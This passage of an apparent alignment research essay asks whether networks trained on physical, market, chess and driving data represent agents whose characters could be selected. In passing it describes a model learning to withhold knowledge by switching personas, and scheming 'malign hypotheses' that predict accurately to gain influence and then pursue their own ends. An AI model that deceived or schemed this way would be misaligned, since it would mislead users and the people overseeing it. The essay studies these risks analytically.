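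Marks and colleagues compare how post-training reuses persona machinery to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates. This reuse is a good reason to treat reweighting as a rough description of post-training in language models. The comparison doesn't apply to a network trained only on temperatures, because it has no persona machinery to adapt. If developers wanted that network to pursue goals, training would have to build the ability.

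Training can produce an agent without pre-training. In 2017, Silver and colleagues reported networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games. Marks and colleagues call the agency of such networks "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like", because no pre-training had supplied any personas. The networks are counterexamples to the premise that training only reweights existing characters. They don't refute the conclusion that no helpful character can be selected, since training didn't select the resulting player from existing characters.

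The word "necessarily" is justified if "persona-like" means drawn from characters in earlier data. It is less justified if "persona-like" means having a human-like psychology. Training to win at Go doesn't require cooperation, but a network that had to cooperate with others during training might develop something like trustworthiness without ever imitating a trustworthy person.

Reweighting can also produce behavior that none of the sources would show. Marks and colleagues imagine a language model that can play Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then withhold information it has, even though Alice never lies and Bob is truthful when he says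 he doesn't know. An earthquake forecasting model could similarly learn to treat faults under cities as active and faults under deserts as quiet. A user might take its more cautious warnings where people live for concern, but the model would contain no character who was concerned.

If an assistant depends on the characters in its pre-training data, changing those characters should change the assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the assistant behave worse after post-training, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. The study also cites evidence that language models resist later training and tend to revert to behaviour learned in pre-training. A developer could also add such descriptions to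 a temperature archive, but the archive would then contain authored text.

### Human values in a record of the Earth

The premise that the network represents no agents seems most likely to hold for data such as planetary orbits. Many other datasets contain traces of human activity, because people heat cities, dam rivers and shake the ground with trains. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argued that any model with enough general predictive power must contain a model of human values, since people are part of the world it predicts.

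Wentworth argues that "predictive power alone is not sufficient to define human values". His example is a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. Such a simulation could predict what they would give up for one another, so it contains their values in the same way that their bodies do. But someone who wanted a machine to serve those values would still have to work out which patterns among the molecules correspond to the values.

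Real networks have limited capacity and cannot track every molecule, so they have to summarise, and Wentworth thinks this makes human values easier to find. A natural abstraction is a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each cell in a tree makes no difference to a distant observer, because random motions of the air mask its effects, but knowing that the object is a tree helps to predict other trees. Image networks of many designs have single neurons or simple directions that respond to trees. Wentworth expected "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and human values to be one component of it, as a branching pattern is a component of a tree.

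Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for predictive power would represent human values in some simple way. If they did, Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that later training on rough data about what people want would make a system use that representation as its goal. Together these give 7–14%, in line with the overall figure of about 10%. For the second step to work, the data must be good enough to point towards human values but so noisy that the system can't score better by modelling how people collected the data. Wentworth warned that such data might not exist.

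In the comments under the essay, Wentworth later narrowed the claim. The things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are very likely natural abstractions, but the values themselves may not be, since they differ more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. A commenter noted that a model trained on language could learn "human values" as people use the phrase, and that researchers could then look for the concept by entering the words and seeing which neurons respond. The commenter doubted this would work well, and thought the everyday concept too contradictory to serve as a goal. An archive of temperatures doesn't contain the phrase at all, so researchers couldn't start from it.

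Another reviewer restated the argument in terms of learning theory. If a network has already learned a lot about people from many observations, it needs fewer labelled examples to learn what they value. But it still needs some, and someone has to specify how the labels relate to the values.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, largely rejects natural abstractions. On that view, an advanced AI would use concepts alien to people, at least where it matters most, so even a very broad archive might not give it a usable concept of human values.

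According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, the natural abstraction hypothesis covers only systems that receive similar data. The essay's example is an inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid contact with the outside world. The islander has no concept of a laptop, but this isn't evidence against natural abstractions, because the islander has never come across one. Similarly, a weather model without a concept of kindness would not refute Wentworth's hypothesis, but even if the hypothesis is true, it gives no reason to expect the model to have that concept. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning gravity is another reason not to assume that an accurate predictor represents everything that produced its data.

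A predictor trained on data without agents may still contain agents. The reviewer who mentioned labelled examples also warned of malign hypotheses, which are explanations of the data that contain scheming agents. Such an agent would predict accurately at first to gain weight, then use its influence for its own ends. Wentworth replied that the hypothesis would lose weight every time it gave anything but its best prediction, and would end with none unless something in its surroundings rewarded it. The reviewer answered that it might need only one harmful output. This dispute mainly concerns ideal predictors that consider a vast range of explanations. A network of limited size is unlikely to predict rainfall by modelling a schemer who understands rainfall when it could predict rainfall directly. Even if such an agent did arise, it would not be the helpful character that developers want.

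### From observation to behaviour

Byrnes attributes the helpfulness of language models to the unusual way that pre-training "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When the next letter in a document is "a", training makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context.

People don't learn this way. Someone watching a skateboarder learns to predict sights and sounds, but to skateboard they must send commands to their own muscles, and no simple rule translates those predictions into commands. They also have to want to skateboard. Byrnes notes that people are more likely to take it up if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. A base model imitates both kinds of person without any such desire.

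Without this direct step, learning what other people want doesn't make an observer want it too. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns what Ahmed wants and what happens to people who queue, but won't want to join him unless they already like ice cream. Similarly, watching water go over a waterfall doesn't make anyone want to jump.

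The direct step still takes place in a network trained on temperatures. If the next reading in the log is 21 °C, training makes the network more likely to output 21. But a thermometer registered that reading, so it contains no kindness or malice for the network to copy, whereas a network that reproduces a letter also reproduces the conduct of the person who wrote it.

People may still have influenced the temperature. Suppose the log comes from a flat whose owner turns up the heating on Sundays, when a frail parent visits. A good predictor will forecast warm Sundays, and with enough other information it might represent the owner's concern for the parent. It would still only output a number, not adjust the heating. Representing the owner's concern would help it predict the temperature, much as knowing Ahmed's taste for ice cream helps the observer predict the queue.

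Engineers could change this by making the boiler heat the flat to whatever temperature the network predicts. The network's outputs would then be commands, and the flat would be warm every Sunday. It would stay warm on Sundays even if the parent stopped coming, because the system's own heating would keep adding warm Sundays to the log. The system would have copied a considerate habit without the motive for it. Whether a network's outputs are only measurements therefore depends partly on its training data and partly on what engineers connect it to.

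Byrnes considers the direct step important because kind words on the internet seldom lead to a betrayal. Suppose that after pre-training, sincerely kind characters have fifty times the weight of characters who only pretend to be kind. If developers then reward kind replies, rude characters lose weight, but sincere and pretended kindness look the same, so the odds between them stay at fifty to one. The formula for conditioning gives the same result, since examples that two sources explain equally well don't change the odds between them. On this account, the favourable odds come entirely from human text, so a model trained on a temperature archive would not have them.

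*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a later essay by the same writer, argues that superintelligent AI will be ruthless by default, despite the evidence from people and language models. That prediction is about powerful systems that pursue goals. It doesn't imply that a temperature forecaster is ruthless, because a forecaster without a kind character may have no aims at all.

### Asking a seismometer forecaster for help

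A seismometer records ground motion, whether the cause is an earthquake, a quarry blast or a passing train. In a thought experiment, the owner of a perfect forecaster of every seismometer on Earth asks it to be helpful. The forecaster gives the true probability of each possible next reading, given all past readings.

The forecaster can't receive a typed request because its only input is ground motion. Its owner might fine-tune it instead, but if being helpful means being accurate, there is nothing left to improve. If being helpful means giving exaggerated warnings, the training examples are evidence that the ground is more active. The forecaster might then also predict more aftershocks, including where nobody needs a warning. With enough training, the owner could teach it to give more useful warnings, but that would be a new skill.

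The owner could also stamp out the request in Morse code beside one of the instruments. Suppose the seismic record contains a few exchanges between trapped miners and rescuers, who tapped messages to each other through the rock. The reply to a tapped question depends on who is listening, what they know and how much they care about the person tapping, so a perfect forecaster has to take all of this into account. If the owner opened with taps that suggested an experienced rescuer was nearby, a rollout might continue with that rescuer's patient reply in simulated ground motion.

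All four conditions of persona selection could hold in this small part of the record. Different people tapped the messages, their traits help to predict the next tap, a rescuer who is careful about one thing is likely to be careful about others, and the taps are the rescuer's own words. The owner would be able to prompt a persona and use the model as a chatbot, though an extremely slow one. The argument therefore fails for the perfect forecaster, because the record contains agents and some outputs are words as well as measurements.

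The perfect forecaster can produce a tapped reply only because it is assumed to be perfect. A real network would almost certainly not learn to do so. Suppose one reading in ten billion belongs to a tapped reply, and modelling the person tapping would reduce the loss on each of those readings by one bit. The average gain would be 10⁻¹⁰ bits per reading. A slightly better model of passing trains would reduce the loss far more, and a handful of exchanges would be far too little data to learn a language from.

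In Bayesian updating, a hypothesis that starts with zero weight always keeps zero weight, but training can change a network in other ways. If "selecting" a character means reweighting those the network already represents, developers can't select one it doesn't represent, though they may still be able to build one. The premise that post-training only reweights is a fair approximation for many language models, but a poor one for a temperature forecaster that developers train to pursue goals.

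The premise that the network represents no agents holds in practice for narrow physical records, but weakens as the record includes more of what people do. The premise about measurements holds strictly for a network that forecasts air temperature and isn't connected to anything, even if people have influenced the air. It fails once the record includes acts in the same form as the network's outputs, as with the tapped messages, or once engineers use the outputs as commands. Replacing the seismometers with microphones would add many more such acts to the record, because the microphones would pick up ordinary conversation, which has authors.

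## When predicting the traces of agents requires a model of the agents

Most records of human activity contain no words. A traffic camera records positions and speeds, and a stock exchange records prices and quantities. Agents caused these trace data, but a network may be able to predict them without representing any agent. If it can, the data do not meet the second condition of persona selection, which is that good prediction requires representing the agents' traits.

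### One turning car and a thousand

Representing an agent's hidden state, such as an intention, plan or belief, improves a forecast only if the history contains evidence about the state and the state affects what happens next. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives the general principle that an optimal predictor needs only the information that the past reveals about the future. A network that predicts a driver's positions doesn't need to represent the driver's taste in music, even though that taste may be as real as the driver's destination.

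Suppose that 30% of the cars approaching a junction turn off. Drivers who are about to turn slow down 90% of the time, and the others slow down 20% of the time. These numbers are invented. When a car slows, the chance that it will turn rises from 30% to

(0.3 · 0.9) / (0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

If the car keeps its speed, the chance falls to about 5%. The forecast for a single car therefore depends heavily on what its driver seems to intend.

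Forecasting how many of the next 1,000 cars will turn is easier, because the base rate is enough. If the drivers decide independently, the expected number is 300, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 · 0.3 · 0.7), or about 14.5. Even when all the cars are in view, a forecaster needs to know only how many have slowed, not which ones. If 410 have, the expected number of turns is still 300 and the standard deviation falls to about 11.

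Even predicting the single car doesn't strictly require a model of its driver. A network could learn that slowing cars turn 66% of the time without representing the driver's intention. Representing the intention becomes more useful when several clues point to it, such as speed, lane and indicator, and when it affects many later movements. The network can then combine the clues into one running estimate instead of learning a separate rule for every combination.

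### What random trading explains

Stock markets contain both kinds of problem. On most exchanges, a trader can submit a limit order, which waits in the order book until somebody accepts its price, or a market order, which trades immediately at the best price available. The spread is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price.

Some facts about markets depend little on what traders think. In *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003) tested a model in which traders place orders at random. With one free parameter, the model explained 96% of the variance of the bid-ask spread in London Stock Exchange data and 76% of the variance of the price diffusion rate, a measure of volatility.

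The effect of large orders on prices is another example. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, and the total price change grows roughly with the square root of the order's size:

price change / daily price range ≈ Y · √(order size / daily volume)

Y is typically between 0.5 and 1. If Y is 0.5 and the price normally moves within a 2% range each day, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%. Measuring this effect normally requires private records of which small orders were part of the same large order. In *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) instead assigned public trades at random to a small number of invented traders, often 20, and treated each run of buying or selling by one invented trader as a large order. They still obtained the square-root law with a realistic value of Y. When they randomly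 swapped buys and sells, the effect disappeared, so the procedure alone did not create it. A network could therefore reproduce this law without information about who made each trade.

Individual traders' plans do matter for predicting the next order. *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory in market-order flow?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2023) uses nine years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that include account identifiers. In a typical market, about a quarter of the traders split large orders into smaller ones, and these traders submitted about 80% of all market orders. As a result, after one buy order, further buy orders are more likely for a long time. For Toyota shares in 2020, the chance that a splitting trader's run of same-direction orders would exceed length L fell roughly as L^−1.62. This means that the longer a trader has been carrying out a plan, the longer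 they are likely to continue. A run that has reached 10 orders has a chance of 2^−1.62, or about one in three, of reaching 20, and a run that has reached 100 has the same chance of reaching 200.

A predictor that could recognise such a plan would forecast the next order better. But public market data don't identify the traders, and Maitrier and colleagues consider it almost impossible to pick out the real large orders accurately. A network might do nearly as well by keeping an average of recent buying and selling in which older orders slowly lose weight. It would then be using the effects of individual plans without representing any individual trader.

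### Language-model methods for markets

Developers now train large networks on market orders in much the same way as on text. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator from Microsoft Research Asia in which a network generates orders and a simulated clearing house matches them. Users can add their own orders and watch the simulated market react. *M3* (2026) describes a model that also generates individual orders and runs them through a matching engine.

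*TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 524 million weights, trained on orders for more than 9,000 US stocks. Each order or cancellation becomes one token, from a vocabulary of 16,384, that encodes its timing, price, size, direction and type. During a rollout, a simulator executes each predicted order and feeds the new price level back to the network. Injecting extra buy orders into one simulated market raised the price, and extra sell orders lowered it.

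Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues judged TradeFM mainly by whether its rollouts resembled real markets. They measured the distance between the distributions of simulated and real price changes over ten seconds, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. TradeFM scored 0.013 and random traders in the same simulator scored 0.376, so TradeFM had learned much more than random order placement. But a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, scored 0.039 without representing any traders. Realistic price changes are therefore weak evidence that a network represents traders.

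TradeFM also trained on sequences from single participants. An extra input indicates whether a sequence comes from one participant or the whole market, so a user can request a single trader's orders, somewhat as one prompts a language model for a character. With the input set to a single participant, order sizes and the gaps between orders reportedly vary less. One would expect that of a single trader, but the network could have learned this statistical difference without representing what any trader wants. The input also doesn't specify which kind of trader to imitate.

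### Trader types in a simulated market

Researchers don't know the hidden state of a real market, so they can't check whether a network has inferred it correctly. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (Acero, 2026) avoids this problem by training networks on four families of simulated market, each with hidden settings that vary from one simulation to the next. In the simplest family, orders arrive independently of one another. In the self-exciting family, each event makes others more likely, as in a Hawkes process. The agent-based family contains different types of trader, and the drifting family combines self-excitation with changing conditions and occasional very large orders.

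The agent-based family has four trader types. Noise traders act at random. Momentum traders buy if the price has risen over the last 50 messages and sell if it has fallen, and mean reverters do the opposite. Market makers keep both buy and sell orders waiting in the book. The mix of types varies between simulations. The network receives only the public stream of orders and cancellations, which doesn't identify who sent them.

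Acero's main networks had 14.2 million weights and predicted the next token from up to 512 messages. For independent orders, Acero could calculate the best possible forecast by Bayes' rule. After 512 messages, the network's average loss differed from that of the ideal forecast by only 0.00034 nats per token, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

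Computing the exact Bayesian forecast was not feasible for the agent-based market, so Acero compared the network with a forecaster given the simulation's full state, including the mix of traders. The network's loss was 0.011 nats higher. Some gap is unavoidable because the network has to infer the state. Acero attributes the whole gap to this disadvantage, but without the exact Bayesian forecast, we can't rule out that avoidable errors by the network contributed to it.

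Acero then used probes to test whether the hidden settings could be read from the networks' internal activity. For comparison, Acero also estimated the settings from 22 hand-picked summary statistics of the orders and from the activity of an untrained network. The table gives R², the share of the variation in each setting that the estimates account for.

| Hidden setting | Trained network | Summary statistics | Untrained network |
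|---|---|---|---|
| Share of momentum traders | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Share of market makers | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Strength of self-excitation | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Speed at which self-excitation fades | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The result for momentum traders is more impressive than the one for market makers, although its R² is lower. Market makers leave an obvious trace because they narrow the spread. It averaged 1.0 tick (the smallest price step) in the third of simulations with the most market makers and 17.4 ticks in the third with the fewest, so a probe can estimate their share quite well even from an untrained network's activity. To detect momentum traders, a network has to relate the direction of orders to earlier price changes. After only 32 messages, the probe's R² for momentum traders' share was already 0.59.

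However, both settings describe a population. A market with many momentum traders is a regime, just as a high-viscosity fluid is. The simulated traders also followed fixed rules and had no private beliefs for the network to infer.

The last two rows of the table concern a market that has no traders, only rules for how one event triggers another. *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (Huang and Wang, 2026) provides an even clearer comparison, a small transformer trained on simulated asset returns whose volatility followed an equation. A probe recovered the hidden volatility with an R² of about 0.9, nearly the same as for the share of momentum traders, so decoding a hidden cause from a network does not show that the cause is an agent.

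Acero also found that the variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Acero held the training data at 400 million tokens and changed the number of market settings it came from. A network trained on one setting had a loss of 3.57 nats on new markets, while one trained on 256 settings had a loss of 1.34, about as low as with unlimited variety. This experiment used the self-exciting family, so it doesn't show how many mixes of traders a network needs.

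The probes show that the network's activity contains information about the trader mix, but not that the network uses it. Acero argues that it must, because forecasts this good would be impossible otherwise. That argument is weaker for the agent-based market, where the exact Bayesian forecast wasn't available. A more direct test would be to change the represented mix and check whether the forecasts change accordingly, which Acero leaves to future work.

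The network also did worse at simulating the traders than at inferring their mix. When Acero fed its predictions back through the matching engine for 2,048 steps, the distribution of spreads was off by 4.9 ticks for the agent-based market, but by at most 0.025 ticks for the independent and self-exciting markets. Acero attributes the difference to feedback, since the simulated traders react to the book and small errors build up. Acero then applied the probe for the trader mix to real NASDAQ orders. The estimated mix changed over the trading day, but this result can't be checked because the true mix is unknown.

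### Buying pressure in real orders

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model for Limit Order Books*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) tested on real data whether a network uses what it represents. Their network is a state-space model, which carries a fixed-size memory forward from token to token. It has 8.2 million weights and was trained on four years of order messages for eight large US stocks. It receives only the messages, never the order book that results from them.

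The team looked for order-flow imbalance, a measure of how much the best bids and offers have shifted in favour of buyers or sellers. It rises, for instance, when people place more buy orders at the best price or when sell orders there disappear. For imbalance over the last 500 messages, a probe of the network's memory had an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for a copy of the network with random weights and 0.12 for the current order book. The current book helps little because it records which orders are waiting now, while imbalance depends on how the book changed. About half of the signal came from messages before the latest 56.

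Mohl and colleagues then shifted the network's memory along the difference between its average under strong buying pressure and its average under strong selling pressure, staying within the range found in real data. The predicted probability that the next message would be a buy rose from 0.42 with the strongest push towards selling to 0.61 with the strongest push towards buying. Thirty control directions, calculated after shuffling the labels, had no comparable effect. The network therefore uses its representation of buying pressure to predict the next message.

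The effect on generated markets was weaker. After each push, the team let the network generate 50 messages and ran them through a matching engine. A push towards selling produced more selling, but the price drifted down only slightly and stayed within the range of the controls. Steering along a direction for trading volume worked better. A strong upward push raised the median number of shares traded from 25 to 187, and a strong downward push lowered it to 1. The network's memory also contained little information about future prices. A simple readout of it explained about 4% of the variation in price changes over the next 25 messages, roughly as much as a readout of the order book did.

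Order-flow imbalance adds up the actions of everyone in the market. If buyers have recently ordered 1,000 more shares than sellers have, the excess may come from one fund partway through a much larger purchase, or from ten people who each bought 100 shares for unrelated reasons. The fund will probably go on buying, while the ten people may be finished, so a network that could tell the cases apart would make better forecasts. Mohl and colleagues found a representation of the total pressure, but their experiments don't show whether the network also represents who is creating it.

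### Finding a single trader

Neither study looked for a representation of an individual trader with beliefs and goals. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) came closer by training transformers on small artificial agents that respond to one another. Each agent is an automaton with a hidden memory state. It receives another agent's output, updates its memory according to probabilistic rules, and produces its own output.

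In an experiment with two agents, the network kept a separate estimate of each one's hidden state, and probes recovered both estimates with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the estimate for one agent with one from a different history and left the other alone. The forecast moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict after the same change. This result is much stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the network used its estimate of that particular agent. The method worked better for some processes than for others.

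Keeping the estimates separate also takes far fewer numbers. In one experiment, up to five agents passed messages around a circle, and tracking each agent together with its latest output took nine states per agent. A single joint estimate for all five would need 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while separate estimates need only 5 · 8 = 40. The trained networks' activity was close to the separate estimates. This saving could lead a network to represent agents individually even though it isn't explicitly trained to.

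But these results don't yet amount to finding a mind. Ehrlich and colleagues use "belief" about an agent to mean an observer's estimate of the automaton's memory. The automaton need not believe anything or pursue any goal. They also prove that any process with two interacting streams of data can be described as two agents responding to each other. One could describe temperature and pressure this way, so separate estimates in a network don't show that the data came from real agents.

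Public market data may also omit too much for a model to form such estimates. In another experiment, the researchers hid one agent's outputs. The ideal observer could then no longer track the agents separately and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The trained networks' activity also became more complex. An exchange's public feed could cause a similar problem because it includes every order but not the name of the trader who placed it.

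A more decisive experiment would use simulated traders with private beliefs, some of them false. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song, 2018) did something similar outside finance, training a network to model agents in simple grid worlds from their behaviour alone. The network passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to predict that Sally will look for an object where she left it, even though someone moved it while she was away.

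In a market version, suppose Anna and Ben both think a share is worth $50. News raises its true value to $60, but only Anna hears it. If the price is $55, Anna should buy and Ben should sell. A network that tracked only the true value would predict that both buy, and one that tracked only the overall buying or selling pressure would have no basis for predicting that they act differently. If the price then fell to $45, Ben should start buying, which a network that had learned only his habit of selling would fail to predict.

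The traders would need labels or recognisable trading styles, so that the history contained evidence about each of them. Researchers could then probe the network for Ben's estimate of the share's value, and check that the probe wasn't just picking up the price, the true value or the order-flow imbalance. They could then change the represented estimate from $50 to $60. At a price of $55, the network should now predict that Ben will buy, while its immediate forecast for Anna should not change. A simulated market without agents but with similar overall statistics would be a useful control.

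Whether a network represents agents' goals would need a separate test. Suppose one trader has to sell 10,000 shares by noon and another only wants to sell above a certain price. If few buyers appear in the morning, the trader with the deadline should accept lower prices as noon approaches, and the other should wait. A network that represented the two goals should predict this difference even when the sales are delayed in a way that was absent from its training data.

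Researchers would have to know each trader's beliefs and goals in advance. *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (Wilinski, Goel and colleagues, 2025) simulated 15 categories of trader and found that a program trained on labelled examples could sort them relatively easily, but programs that grouped them without labels could give misleading results. Clusters in a network's activity would be similarly poor evidence if researchers simply named them after kinds of trader. Real account identifiers, like those in the Tokyo records, could help test whether a network recognises a plan to split an order. They wouldn't be enough for the false-belief test, because the records include the traders' actions but not their beliefs.

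## Drivers, chess players and battlefield movements as implicit characters

Chess records show which player made each move, whereas public market data don't show which trader placed an order. Chess players also have Elo ratings, which measure their strength from their results and range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. Researchers can therefore check what a network has learned about the person behind the moves. Vehicle tracks and battlefield footage also follow individuals, but they don't include a comparable rating.

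### Player strength in a chess model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the model learned only to predict the next character. It received neither the rules of chess nor the players' ratings. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal, and a probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with 99.6% accuracy.

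Karvonen then tested whether the activity also contained information about how strong the player with the white pieces was. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, so some of the clues are easy to find even without training the network.

To check whether the model used its estimate, Karvonen calculated a skill vector the way other researchers calculate persona vectors, using 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The model then played thousands of games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. The table gives its win rate, which counts a draw as half a win.

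| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Board after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drops are weak evidence because many kinds of disturbance would make a network play worse, although more than 98% of its moves stayed legal. Making a network play better by accident is much harder. A game that starts with 20 random moves looks like a game between very weak players, which would explain the large gain after random moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, and the model apparently went on to predict weak moves until the skill vector restored much of its strength. There was less to restore on the standard board. Karvonen suggests that the model was already playing near its limit there, since the average rating in its training games was higher than its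 own level.

This is very similar to persona selection. The opening moves are evidence about who is playing, and they change what the model predicts. Editing the model's internal activity can partly reverse this change. The trait here belongs to one person, unlike the mix of traders in a whole market that Acero's network represented.

### What changes when a model plays weakly

Newer chess models receive the players' ratings as an input. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single network that imitates players across a wide range of strengths. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used this network to test whether a simulated beginner has less information about the board than a simulated expert. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

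Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts, using the best moves as the correct answers. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layers were trained only on activity from the highest rating setting.

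A real beginner may overlook that a knight is under attack. When Maia-2 imitates a beginner, its internal activity represents the attack, but the move it predicts does not address the threat. The weakness therefore belongs to the simulacrum, not the simulator, as with janus's student who fails an algebra test. But the probes covered only facts about the current board, so a simulated beginner might still lack other things, such as plans several moves deep.

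The experiment also gives some evidence that chess skills are linked. Raising the rating setting improved Maia-2's handling of many kinds of threat at once. Retraining the last layer for one concept helped with that concept, but on positions about other concepts the retrained layer did worse than the original in every rating band except the lowest.

### Imitating a particular person

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2 that represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors:

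e(k) = (1 − k/5000) · e_weak + (k/5000) · e_strong

A player rated 1500 is thus 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". Apart from the two players' ratings, Maia-3 receives only the current position and the seven before it, yet it correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves in online games. The earlier positions improve its predictions substantially, although they hardly matter for which move is best. Monroe and colleagues point out that people form plans and reveal weaknesses as they play. Going back 31 positions instead of seven brought no significant gain, which suggests that the earlier positions help mostly by showing a player's current plan. Lasting traits other than strength should have shown up more clearly over more positions.

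Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tried to capture such traits in *Learning to Imitate with Less* by adapting Maia-2 to give each player a separate vector. For a new player, they used about 20 games to find similar players the network already represented, averaged those players' vectors, and adjusted the result to fit the new player's moves. This raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 51.4% to 53.2%. Part of the system could also identify a player among 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy from about 20 games.

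It may seem odd that players are so easy to recognise when knowing who they are improves the forecasts so little. But a slight habit becomes clear over many moves. Suppose that, in a certain kind of position, Alice exchanges queens 60% of the time and Boris 40%. Knowing that Alice is playing raises the accuracy of the best forecast from 50% to only 60%. If a player has exchanged queens in 60 of 100 such positions, however, the odds that it is Alice are

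(0.6 / 0.4)⁶⁰ · (0.4 / 0.6)⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1

The same reasoning can reveal a player's strength. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes a network that predicts Go moves from the position, the date and both players' ranks. Because the network gives the probability of a move at each rank, one can infer a player's likely rank from their moves.

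Among top players, personal style adds even less. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, gave Maia-2 a vector for each of 16 champions, which raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. The champions could still be told apart by the overall distribution of their moves, though some of the differences may reflect the era in which they played. In *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), giving a model the results of a chess engine's search raised its accuracy for online players rated above 3000 from 60.1% to 66.1%, and a vector for personal style added another 0.2 percentage points. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, fine-tuned copies of Karvonen's model, each on one grandmaster's games, and called the results personas, but they note that elite styles largely overlap.

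Chess records meet all four conditions of persona selection, but only for a narrow kind of character. Many people played the games, and their strength helps to predict their moves. A single rating predicts many kinds of mistake. The output is a player's own move, so selecting a strong player makes the system play better. But strength is a skill, and nearly all the players have the same aim of winning. A list of moves gives almost no information about whether somebody is honest or kind, so representing either trait would do little to help a network predict moves.

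### Driving styles

Self-driving cars use motion forecasters, networks that predict where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will go next. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, studied three of these networks, which take as input a road user's recent motion, a map and the state of the traffic lights. They compared the networks' activity in opposite cases, such as low and high speed, to obtain similar steering directions, called control vectors, for speed, acceleration, turning direction and type of road user. Adding a multiple of the speed vector changed the predicted speed almost in proportion to the multiple, from half to one and a half times the original speed.

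Three of the four vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The speed vector was 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector. Turning a predicted pedestrian into a vehicle is therefore almost the same edit as making the pedestrian faster. These traits do come bundled together, but they describe how things move and have little to do with what a driver is like.

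In another test, Taş and Wagner imitated a calmer driving style by altering recorded traffic so that everything moved about half as fast after the moment of the forecast. Without steering, one of the networks predicted speeds that were too high, and its forecasts had a 22.0% overlap rate with other road users. Steering the network towards half speed lowered the rate to 17.4%, but stronger steering, towards a 70% reduction in speed, raised it to 18.9%. Overlaps were rarest when the predicted speed matched the real one, so the improvement probably came from better forecasts rather than more careful driving.

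Some driving simulators let users choose a style directly. *PersonaDrive* (2026) describes one that keeps a separate database of human demonstrations for each style. It retrieves examples from the chosen database and passes them to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. Its driving score with no style selected was 4.6% higher than that of SimLingo, an earlier system. It also did better than its competitors in every style, and drove faster or slower as instructed. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), simulated drivers with settings such as "cautious" mostly behaved accordingly, but not in every scene.

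*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) also checked simulated driving styles against people's judgement, by comparing simulated trajectories with 3,901 real ones that five experienced drivers had labelled by style. It also matched three simulated accidents to real accident reports. However, this simulator relies on a language model, and PersonaDrive's driving model also takes language as input. What these systems represent about careful drivers may come partly from text, so they are poor evidence of what a network can learn from vehicle tracks alone.

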